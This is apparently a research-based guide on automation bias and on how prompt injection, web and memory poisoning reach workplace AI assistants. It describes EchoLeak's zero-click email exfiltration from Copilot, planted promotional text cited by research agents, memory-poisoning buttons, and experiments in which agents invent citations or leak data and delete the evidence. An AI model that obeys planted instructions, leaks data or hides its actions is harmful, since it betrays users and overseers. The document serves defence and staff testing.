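People may also be lenient with a tool before they have seen how well it works. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was plainly wrong, as a list showed which of the five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest read that an AI had.

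When the proposed mark was too harsh and was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair one. Labelling it as AI-generated instead widened that gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, and by 0.20 points without adjustment. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. That explanation is shaky, because teachers in both versions rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. The experiment also can't show attention declining, since each teacher saw only one case. But it does show that making a check easy isn't enough. The information needed to work out the fair mark was on the screen, yet even the teachers who thought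 they were correcting a colleague missed that mark by more than a point on average.

If the same asymmetry held in purchasing, buyers would be slower to question an assistant's criticism of a supplier than its praise. That would help a supplier who wants to discredit a competitor, but one experiment on school marks is weak evidence that buyers behave this way.

### How far the evidence reaches

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that trust in the tool and task complexity were the main drivers of automation bias. Time pressure and heavy workloads made it worse, while professional experience and more effort spent checking reduced it. Experience gave only partial protection in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from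 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In those three, people tended to accept advice that matched their existing beliefs and resist advice that didn't. Cooke concluded much the same about West Midlands Police. A buyer who likes her supplier may accept the assistant's good news about it for the same reason, regardless of how reliable the assistant has been.

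The review is narrower than its totals suggest. One study on identifying aircraft supplied 9,000 of the participants, nearly half. The review covers peer-reviewed journal articles from January 2015 to April 2025 and leaves out preprints and conference papers, where much of the work on newer AI agents appears. In most of the tasks, people judged one recommendation at a time, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. The buyer has to judge a paragraph that mixes four claims from four sources, and she may not realise that each claim needs its own check. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing, so a manager can't tell from their review whether staff need more time to check or need to go back to making their own enquiries.

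### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking every answer would be a poor use of the buyers' time. A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. That expected loss is the chance that a claim is harmful, times the share of harmful claims the check catches, times the loss from acting on one.

Say a check costs $2, or three minutes of a buyer who costs the company $40 an hour, and finds half of the harmful claims. With one harmful claim in 1,000 answers, the check pays only if the loss would exceed

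$2 / (0.001 × 0.5) = $4,000

Checking all 1,000 of the department's daily answers would cost $2,000 a day and catch one harmful claim every two days, which comes to the same $4,000 per harmful claim caught.

A buyer who accepts the assistant's answer about a $300 order of work gloves without checking it is delegating sensibly. If she also accepts, without checking, its answer that a supplier of safety-critical seals holds a valid certificate, she is being complacent, even though she has had the same run of good answers in both cases. The relevant loss is the damage from acting on a false answer, which can be far more than the price of the order if, for example, a cheap seal fails and stops a production line.

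The threshold depends on how often a check finds the harmful claims. If the buyer found only 39% of them, the rate at which the programmers fixed silent defects, the threshold would rise to about $5,100. If the buyer found one in eleven, it would be $22,000. A half-hearted check takes almost as long as a careful one, so checking becomes harder to justify as attention falls, and a manager who only orders more checks may gain very little. Two minutes spent looking at an independent register could be worth more than ten minutes with the supplier's brochure.

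Which answers she checks also matters. Suppose that one answer in ten repeats a claim from an outsider with something to gain, and that these answers contain nine-tenths of the harmful claims. Nine in 1,000 of them would then contain a harmful claim, and a check would pay for itself once the potential loss exceeded about $440. For the other answers, the threshold rises to $36,000. Buyers who know which sentences came from a supplier can check those and leave most of the rest alone.

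Dell'Acqua's model also shows a weakness in this calculation. The $2 is the buyer's own time, while the company would bear most of the $4,000 loss. A buyer who weighs her own costs honestly may therefore still check less than the company would want. If all 40 buyers reason this way, the department is responsible for the lapse, rather than any one buyer.

### When someone chooses the costly cases

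An average error rate is a fair guide only when errors fall more or less at random. Errors from outdated web pages do, since such a page is as likely to be about gloves as about seals, but a fraudster will target the answer that moves the most money.

On a typical day, a false claim might cost $200 in 990 of the department's 1,000 answers and $50,000 in the other ten. If the day's one harmful claim falls at random, the expected loss is $698. That is well below the $4,000 cost of checking everything, so a manager who looked only at the average would decide against it. But if an adversary plants one in fifty of the harmful claims, always in one of the ten costly answers, the planted claims account for $1,000 a day of expected loss. That is more than all the accidental ones together, though the overall error rate is still one in 1,000.

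An attacker can also exploit a fixed threshold. If staff check only when more than $4,000 is at stake, he can send several false invoices for $3,900 each. Some unpredictable checks below the threshold would make this riskier. He can also choose claims that the usual check won't catch. If buyers test a statement by opening its source, and the attacker controls that source, the detection rate falls from the one-half used in the calculation to almost zero.

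Past reliability is least useful for predicting how an assistant will handle deliberate deception. Six months of sound answers may show that it copes with ordinary web pages, but they are very little evidence of what it will do with a page that somebody wrote last week to deceive it. If nobody has attacked the department before, the buyer will also have had no practice in dealing with an attack. For payments and changes of bank details, the department should base the amount of checking on what an attacker could gain, regardless of the assistant's record.

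### People also ignore good advice

More suspicion may not always make people more accurate. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters who underestimate the machine make more accurate decisions because distrust leads them to examine more applications. But the model assumes that an examination always gives the right answer, and his own experiment suggests otherwise. The stronger tool was right about 85% of the time on its own. By Collins's calculation, recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time, so their interventions made the results worse. Collins concludes that for simple predictions of this kind, the firm should remove the recruiters instead of trying to make them more attentive.

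Radiologists made a similar mistake in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment that varied the information they received. They gave AI predictions too little weight, which is partly why the predictions did not always improve their performance. Information about the patient's circumstances did help.

These results count against encouraging general distrust of assistants, which would also have costs. If one sound answer in twenty prompts a buyer to make an unnecessary $20 enquiry, the average check costs $3 instead of $2, and the threshold rises from $4,000 to $6,000. But the results don't show that buyers should defer to their assistant. The recruiters were guessing at mathematical ability from a CV and had little to add to a tool built for that prediction, whereas a buyer who rings the certifier gets a fact the assistant may not have had.

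The same person can also make both errors in one morning. She may reject a correct notice period because she remembers a different one from the last contract, then accept the forum comment about the competitor because she knows nothing about that company.

The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, when the two overlapped. Office workers can easily make the same error. For example, a buyer might be told by the assistant that a supplier is certified, find the certificate on the supplier's website, and conclude that two sources agree. If the assistant took its claim from that website, she has only one source.

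## Finding out what outside content can reach

A buyer needs to know where the assistant looked to tell whether its answer and a supplier's website are two sources or one. One person can work out much of this in advance for all 40 buyers by listing what the assistant reads and what it can do.

### Making the inventory

The inventory has a row for each connection, such as web search or the mailbox, because administrators can often switch connections off separately. Each row answers five questions:

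1. What does the assistant read through this connection?
2. Who can write to that source?
3. What private data does the assistant see there?
4. What can it send or change?
5. What does it remember in later sessions?

The person making the inventory can answer some of these questions from the product's settings, but the labels can mislead. Microsoft, for example, counts a supplier's email as work data. To test a folder, they can save a harmless invented fact in it, such as the code name of a project that doesn't exist, and ask the assistant about it from an ordinary buyer's account. A correct answer proves that the assistant can read the folder, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it can't, because the search may have missed the file.

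Copilot draws on whatever the user has permission to open, so the private data it can use depends on who is asking. If the head of purchasing can open salary files, the row should mention salaries.

An assistant can send information out in ways that are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers a link for the user to click.

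The inventory should also cover assistants that nobody approved. At West Midlands Police, the chief constable did not know for months that a colleague had used Copilot, so a list of approved software would not have included it. The simplest way to find these assistants is to ask the buyers what they use and promise not to punish them for the answer. Default settings also change, so someone has to be responsible for keeping the inventory current.

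### Who can write to a source

When a supplier emails a brochure and a buyer saves it in the department's contracts folder, the brochure is still outside content. The supplier chose every word, and the model reads the same words wherever the file is stored. Saving it may make matters worse, because the file is separated from the email address that showed who sent it.

An internal store counts as containing outside content if someone outside the organisation could have added text to it without an employee agreeing. Many internal stores meet that test. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says that those at risk include teams that query their own internal documents with AI, because one poisoned document can plant instructions. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a case, described by a security executive, in which attackers wrote text into a company's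 own security logs and the agent reading them stopped recording the attackers' activity.

A folder with several kinds of writers should take the class of its least trusted writers until somebody splits it up. The assistant's own answers need the same care. If a buyer saves an answer in the renewal file, the forum comment about the competitor ends up in an internal document under her name, and next year the assistant may quote it as company knowledge.

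Signed contracts are harder to classify. The supplier may have drafted half the clauses, but the company has read and accepted them, so the contract is a good source for its own terms. However, the person who signed it approved only the text they could see, and a file can also contain hidden text. The department could store a new copy containing only the visible text.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the three conditions for an unnoticed leak the "lethal trifecta": private data, content that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. The department can use them to decide quickly which tools to restrict first, because removing any one condition prevents leaks by this route.

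The test has to cover everything the assistant can use in the same conversation. An assistant connected to both web search and a contracts folder can read a hostile page, look up a price in a contract and put that price in a search query, even if web search alone can't access the contracts and the folder connection alone can't send anything out. A single connection can also make all three steps possible. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. It could read reports written by the public, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

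Security software suppliers offer filters that detect planted instructions. Willison distrusts them and calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with less authority can trick it into using its powers for them. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the centre advises organisations to set fixed limits on what a model can do, as well as trying to keep malicious text away from it.

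Such limits can make AI agents less capable. David C mentioned one possible solution, and The Record reports that its proposer accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the trifecta in a workplace assistant is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. In their demonstration, an outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal work question, Copilot drew on the email to answer, and confidential information went to the outsider as the answer appeared on the screen.

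*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee had to use Copilot, but she did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, and at most she would have seen what looked like a broken image. However careful she was, she could have avoided the attack only by not using Copilot.

In *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, says that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and files it had fetched, and that Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organisations exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on 11 June. It told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected. The case shows what an outsider could have done, but not how often such thefts happen. The flaw's severity is also open to judgement.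 Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an email could make it look for sensitive messages in the inbox and send their contents out. The data left from the service's own computers, so a company watching its own network might have found no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

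Microsoft has since published notices of further Copilot flaws that could disclose information, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and a command injection flaw that it says it has fully mitigated. These may not have worked the same way as EchoLeak, but neither required customers to do anything. Vendors usually fix such flaws quickly. Willison warns that they can't do so when the problem is a combination of tools that the customer has assembled. Only the department's administrators can separate those tools.

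### False claims pass the test

The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it does not cover an assistant that reads a false statement and repeats it to a buyer. That can happen without the assistant having access to private data or sending anything out. According to Help Net Security, the security firm Forcepoint regards an assistant that can only summarise web pages as low-risk. That is fair for theft and payments, but a summary can still lead somebody to choose the wrong supplier.

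Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The agents repeatedly returned to the same pages on sites where the public can write, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. When the researchers added a short promotional text to one such page, as few as 13 words could be enough for agents to retrieve the text in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cite it in 38–51% of reports. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes the second range as a share of only the sessions that retrieved the page, which would make the overall citation rate lower.

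In one test described in Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026), an AI agent recommended a Mexican restaurant in Austin that did not exist and cited the page where it had found it. The researchers altered pages only after the agents had fetched them, so nothing false went onto the live web. They tested three open-source agents but no commercial products. Because no readers took part, the study measures how easily a false claim gets into a report, but not whether anyone would act on it.

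Dropping all pages written by the public stopped the attack, but it also made the reports worse. The researchers could not reliably detect the planted text. Google's spam rules now forbid attempts to manipulate its AI answers, though a planted comment may look like ordinary advice.

The department therefore needs to go through the inventory again and ask what harm a false statement from each source could cause. A research tool with no access to company data comes last in the trifecta ranking, but it belongs near the top of this second ranking if the company uses its reports to choose who supplies safety-critical seals.

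### What the assistant remembers

Some assistants save facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the software supplies this memory to the model as trusted context, so a planted entry can affect every later request that recalls it. A web page that the buyer visited in March may influence a renewal in September. This is why the inventory covers what the assistant remembers.

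In a February report, Microsoft (2026) described commercial attempts to do this, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A user clicks a button on a company's website that offers to summarise the page with AI. Her assistant opens with a request already filled in. The request produces the summary, but it is also written to make the assistant favour the company in future. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief forgets that he clicked such a button, and weeks later he signs a contract worth millions on the assistant's advice.

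Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses and one of them a security vendor. Free tools exist for adding the buttons to a website. The researchers counted links to AI assistants in email traffic, but did not measure how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Microsoft also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

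Unlike EchoLeak, this method depends on a click, so a careful user has some chance of avoiding it. Users can also view or delete their saved memories in Copilot's settings, or turn the feature off. Microsoft has published searches that security staff can run on up to 30 days of email and Teams messages to look for such links, and organisations with its link-checking service can see who clicked. The invented department could use these to get its own figure, which would be more useful to it than Microsoft's total.

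Deleting a planted entry is more reliable than waiting for it to lose its effect. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of several memory systems, planted entries had less effect once ordinary conversations had filled the memory, because more entries competed for recall, but they still worked some of the time.

### How many planted instructions are on the web

Google searched for known patterns of planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month. A model then sorted the candidates, and people reviewed the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

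Google did not publish the counts behind the 32% rise, so it could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and a search for known patterns misses new ones. Most of what Google found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners, with only a few attempts to steal data. Google does not appear to have published a later figure.

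In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the slightly earlier October 2025 archive, some 1.2 billion addresses. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. If the department's assistant read 5,000 pages a day, and these were a random sample of the archive, it would come across one such page about every 25 working days.

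Most of those encounters would have no effect. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the planted instructions worked at most 8% of the time, and that was with smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the model received the page with its structure intact. But an assistant's search results are not a random sample, and someone who wants to influence buyers of seals will write pages about seals.

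The purposes of the instructions matter more to the department than their total number. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services and classified 15,387 instructions. Website owners used thousands of them to try to identify AI systems or keep them away from the sites' material. Another 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, source or person, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets. On the public web, then, promotion is far more common than data theft, and the trifecta does not cover promotion.

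The scans do not show that theft is a negligible risk, because both looked at web pages. EchoLeak arrived by email, and a thief targeting one company has no reason to publish anything. Site operators had written 80.6% of the instructions in the archive, and only 1.8% came from the commenters people worry about, so an assistant that avoided forums would still be exposed to most of the instructions.

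More recent reports describe further cases but don't give an updated total. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Such text can't cause a payment if the assistant has no way to make one.

### Four rows for the purchasing department

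The invented department's assistant has three connections, and a fourth is on trial.

| Connection | What it reads | Who can write there | Private data it sees | What it can send or change | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Public pages | Anyone | Whatever the question reveals | Search queries | Saved facts, perhaps including a favoured supplier |
| Mailbox | All of the buyer's mail | Colleagues, and anyone with her address | Negotiations and prices | Links and images in answers | Chat history |
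| Contracts folder | Contracts, quotations, certificates | Staff, and suppliers whose files staff saved | Prices and notice periods | Links and images in answers | Chat history |
| Order system (on trial) | Orders and supplier records | Staff, and suppliers who update their details online | Bank details and volumes | Orders and supplier records | Any record it has changed |

Together, these connections give the assistant the whole trifecta several times over.

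**Web search** moves to a separate workspace that cannot open mail or contracts and has its memory turned off. The buyer asks there whether the competitor has stopped making the seal, then types the finding and its source into the renewal file herself. Instructions planted on a web page can no longer reach the contract prices, though she could still reveal a price by typing it into her question. She loses the ability to compare an internal paper with the web in one step, which Microsoft presents as one of Copilot's attractions. The change also doesn't stop her from copying a false claim about the competitor into the file.

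The **mailbox** is harder to deal with because it receives both outside content and private data. Aim Labs says that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email, and the department does the same with its assistant. Buyers then have to read their suppliers' messages themselves. This may be an improvement for the renewal, since the claim about punctual deliveries came from the supplier's own representative, and the buyer will have to ring the warehouse again to check it.

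The department separates the documents in its contracts folder by author. It moves brochures, quotations and certificates to a folder that the assistant can't search, and leaves clean copies of the signed contracts in place. The assistant can still tell the buyer about the 60 days' notice, but she looks up the certificate in the certifier's register. Somebody has to sort the old files, and new ones will end up in the wrong place unless the buyers know the rule.

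The assistant stays connected to the **order system** for the trial but can no longer change supplier records. It can prepare orders for a person to approve, while the finance team handles changes to bank details without it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports David C's advice that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. One altered account number could send every later payment to a thief, and the assistant would save the finance team only a few minutes on each change.

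## Testing and training staff with planted errors

Even if the assistant's connections are restricted, buyers still have to catch false claims. Whoever runs the assistant needs to know how often they would, and can't find out just by asking them. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, about three-quarters of participants felt able to spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more attacks than the others.

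Planting errors is a better way to find out. This means deliberately putting faults into an output to see whether people notice them. Li and colleagues did this throughout their experiment, and both its design and its mistakes are useful to anyone planning a workplace test.

### What people noticed with three kinds of warning

Li and colleagues recruited 303 participants online and gave them simulated workplaces with working email, CVs and code. Each person did three of nine tasks with an AI agent in a session of about 40 minutes. The tasks included writing cover letters, choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, comparing transport prices and answering a question from the web.

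Every task contained an attack. In the web search task, the agent stopped searching and invented its citations. In the travel task, it added $10 to one company's fare, which made a rival look cheaper. In the mail task, it sent personal information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence.

Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder with every answer, or an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. The alert interrupted the work until the participant acknowledged it.

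The researchers then asked whether people had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" and, if so, what. With the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The share who noticed something was 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The alert seems to have raised correct identification to 17.2%, although the paper labels that figure inconsistently.

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others:

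| Task | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Mail | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. It is easy to look over a letter or open a citation, but checking a travel plan or an email exchange takes longer. The mail task may have had a simpler problem, because the agent had deleted the messages that would have exposed it. A buyer who gets an alert about a certificate can look in the certifier's register, but an alert won't help her much if the records she would check have been deleted.

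### Six ways of missing an attack

Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thought in what participants wrote. The first is "task-focused tunneling", in which people focus so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. Only 24% of those who got the disclaimer noticed it. In "partial verification", people check the first few results and trust the rest if those are right. A buyer does this when she confirms the notice period but doesn't check the certificate.

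Some participants saw a risk but accepted it because the agent was so useful ("utility override"). Others assumed that an agent that worked well must also be safe ("algorithmic adherence"). Good experiences made people less careful over time ("vigilance degradation"), as a run of sound answers does in the purchasing department. One teacher had believed that AI output needed double or triple checking, but decided that this agent "was just fine".

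The last pattern, "transparency preference", is the most awkward for anyone designing warnings, because some people took a warning as a sign of a well-run system. Many of those who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack said their trust in AI had risen. In the alert group, people who missed the attack also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it did (4.59 out of 5 against 3.96). A buyer who reacts this way may miss a false certificate date and then check even less the next time.

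The comments illustrate the patterns but don't show how common each one is. Li and colleagues also describe a "security mindset" that protects people. As part of their evidence, they report that participants who said the agent's work did not match their expectations noticed 24.3% of attacks, compared with 6.9% for the others. This is nearly circular, because someone who has just spotted an error will naturally say that the work did not match their expectations.

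### Problems with the figures

The headline percentages appear to be shares of tasks, though the paper presents them as shares of people. The 8.6% figure matches 47 of 549 tasks, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed an attack at least once.

The inconsistent group sizes are a more serious problem. According to the methods section, the researchers randomly assigned people to the warnings in groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Random assignment to equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split. If the assignment was not random, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

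Even if the smaller groups are comparable, they support only part of the conclusion. The gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is too large to be chance. But the difference between the reminder and the alert, 36 against 45 tasks out of 180, could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that interrupting people works better than reminding them. The figures for single tasks are even less certain, because only about 20 people did each task with the alert. The 50% for web search is about ten people (95% interval roughly 30% to 70%), and the 15% for mail is about three (5% to 36%).

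Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with IT or coding expertise noticed less than everyone else. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for experts (about 14 of 207 tasks) and 9.6% for the others (about 33 of 342). A gap of that size would appear about one time in four if the two groups were equally observant. Experts also noticed less with the other two warnings, and people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed significantly less than those without. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did, so a manager shouldn't assume that experts need either more testing or less.

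Every task contained an attack, so the false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that people wrongly flag, is unknown. "Unsure" also counted as noticing, so a participant who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score. Some of the alert's apparent benefit may therefore be general suspicion, though the rise in correct identification suggests that not all of it was.

A real alert also depends on software that can recognise a suspicious answer, whereas the researchers knew where each fault was because they had planted it. Filters often miss false statements that contain no command, and if software could reliably spot a false certificate date, it could remove the date without alerting the buyer.

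Finally, the sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task asks whether the person noticed anything odd and then, two questions later, reveals that one letter had been manipulated. Participants therefore had good reason to say yes when asked about their second and third tasks. They also rated the danger of each attack after learning about it. They rated the attack on the medical report 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. These ratings don't show what anyone knew while working, although Li and colleagues conclude that people knew the risk and failed to act on it.

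### A test for the purchasing department

The invented department can avoid most of these problems with a test that runs for 60 working days.

1. **Ask for consent.** The organisers tell all 40 buyers that some answers in the coming months will contain harmless planted errors, without saying when. They promise to report only group totals and not to use the results in appraisals. UC San Diego Health, which sends its staff fake phishing emails, gave them a similar assurance about their jobs, according to Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Suppose 30 buyers agree.
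2. **Choose errors that a reasonable check would find.** One answer might give a certificate's expiry date as a year later than the certifier's register does. The errors should never say anything damaging about a real supplier. A few people outside the test, who know that an error is there, try to find it first, and the organisers drop any error that these people can't find.
3. **Plant them rarely.** Each buyer gets two, which comes to one a day across the group. The 30 buyers read about 750 answers a day, so errors stay nearly as rare as usual. Putting one in every fifth answer would be quicker, but the buyers would soon start looking for them.
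4. **Keep the errors inside the department.** They go only into renewals that a manager must countersign, and that manager knows about the test and corrects the file the same day.
5. **Add sound controls.** For each planted error, the organisers pick four ordinary answers of the same kind and have a second person confirm that they are correct. That makes 240 controls.
6. **Debrief everyone.** Each buyer sees her two errors and the check that would have exposed them, whether or not she caught them. Someone also deletes the planted claims from saved answers and from the assistant's memory.

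If preparing and clearing up each error takes half an hour, the test uses 30 hours, or $1,200 at $40 an hour.

The consent notice will make some buyers more alert, and the ten who decline may be the ones who check least, so the result will probably make the department look more careful than it is. Buyers may also warn one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, divided employees into 30 groups to make this harder, and never sent anyone the same email twice. Forty people who share an office will talk anyway, so the planted errors should vary too. The organisers should also leave the debriefing until the end, since a buyer who has had hers is no longer an untrained subject. The only exception is when a buyer reports an error. They should then tell her at once that it was planted, so that she doesn't waste time on it.

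The organisers keep three scores, because each can mislead by itself.

| Score | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The buyer flags the answer before anyone asks her about it | She may flag a great many answers |
| Identifying | She says which claim is false | She may know and still let it through |
| Acting | The false claim is absent from the renewal she submits | She may have left the date out for some other reason |

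### What nine out of 60 means

Suppose the buyers notice nine of the 60 planted errors. The detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that people notice, is then 15%. But another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different number, so the report to management should include a 95% interval. Wilson's formula works well for small samples like this. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

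[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which here comes to

(0.150 + 0.032 ± 0.096) / 1.064

or about 8% to 26%.

This interval assumes the 60 results are independent, but they come from 30 people who were each tested on two errors. A buyer who catches one error is probably more likely to catch the other. If the correlation were 0.3, the 60 results would give about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 7% to 28%.

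The controls show whether the 15% reflects attention or guesswork. If the buyers also flagged 15% of the sound answers, they would not be telling good answers from bad. If they flagged only 12 of the 240 sound answers, a false alarm rate of 5% with an interval of about 3% to 9%, they would be telling them apart, though poorly.

A manager can also use the detection rate in the earlier calculation of when a $2 check is worth making. If the buyers' usual check catches 15% of harmful claims, and one answer in 1,000 contains such a claim, the check pays for itself only when more than about $13,000 is at stake. Across the interval for the detection rate, that threshold ranges from about $7,700 to $25,000. Even if it is $7,700, sending buyers to the certifier's register would probably achieve more than telling them to be careful.

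A second test after training is harder to interpret. With 60 planted errors in each round, the rate would have to rise from 15% to about 37% for the department to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference.

The errors in the second round might also be easier to spot. In the hospital's simulations, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the weakest email and 30.8% on the strongest, a far bigger difference than any training produced. The department can account for this by giving half the buyers one set of errors first and the other half the second set, then swapping. It would also need to leave some buyers untrained until after the second round, because otherwise it can't tell the effect of training from the effect of a quieter month.

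### Learning from failures in the laboratory

Planted errors may also teach people to check. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with engineering students who supervised the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of the students also saw the aid fail twice by raising no alarm when a fault occurred.

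In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures in training. Only 23 students remained in the analysis, so the difference amounts to about six people, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed alarm the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one.

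For the last fault, the aid did raise the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in both groups. Practice with missing alarms had led students to watch for that particular failure. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

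Practice at spotting lapsed certificates may therefore not help the department's staff spot changed bank details. The planted errors should cover each kind of mistake that matters, including a wrong internal fact and a claim backed only by the supplier's word.

Practice did reduce acceptance of wrong diagnoses when it included some. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar task that ended with a wrong diagnosis. Two of those who had already seen the aid get one wrong (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of those who had not (20.4%). Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an error checked more throughout the session, although both groups checked a great deal, opening 97.4% and 92.0% of the readings they needed. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a week.

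Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. A test that records only whether a buyer opened the register would count a buyer who did the same as careful.

Telling people about failures may help. In an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, *Check the box!* (2023) found that people checked more after learning that the system could make errors, but not after being reminded that they were responsible for the decision. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people followed the wrong diagnosis even after practice.

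The students also had an easier job than a buyer does. They had spent hours learning to find faults by hand. The next failure then came within two hours, whereas a buyer may wait weeks for the next harmful claim.

### What phishing simulations add

Many employers already send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These programmes show how this kind of training works on busy people over many months, although clicking a link is a different mistake from believing an assistant's false statement about a certificate.

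Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 hospital employees through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned four-fifths of them to various kinds of training, while the control group saw only an error page when they clicked. The trained employees' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. This difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the 62-point gap that Bahner and colleagues found for the first missed alarm.

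A typical simulation caught only about one employee in ten, so the other nine learned nothing from it. More than half of those who landed on a training page left within ten seconds, and they completed only 24% of the sessions. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful to begin with. For static pages, each additional completed session was associated with a higher risk of failing. The hospital's compulsory annual course also made no visible difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

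In another field trial, which ran for 15 months with 14,000 employees, people who received phishing training did worse than those who did not, according to Ho and colleagues. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by the group that ran the trial, found a benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder of the threat. Employees rarely read the training material because they lacked time and saw little use in it. The study concludes that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the people who fall for it most.

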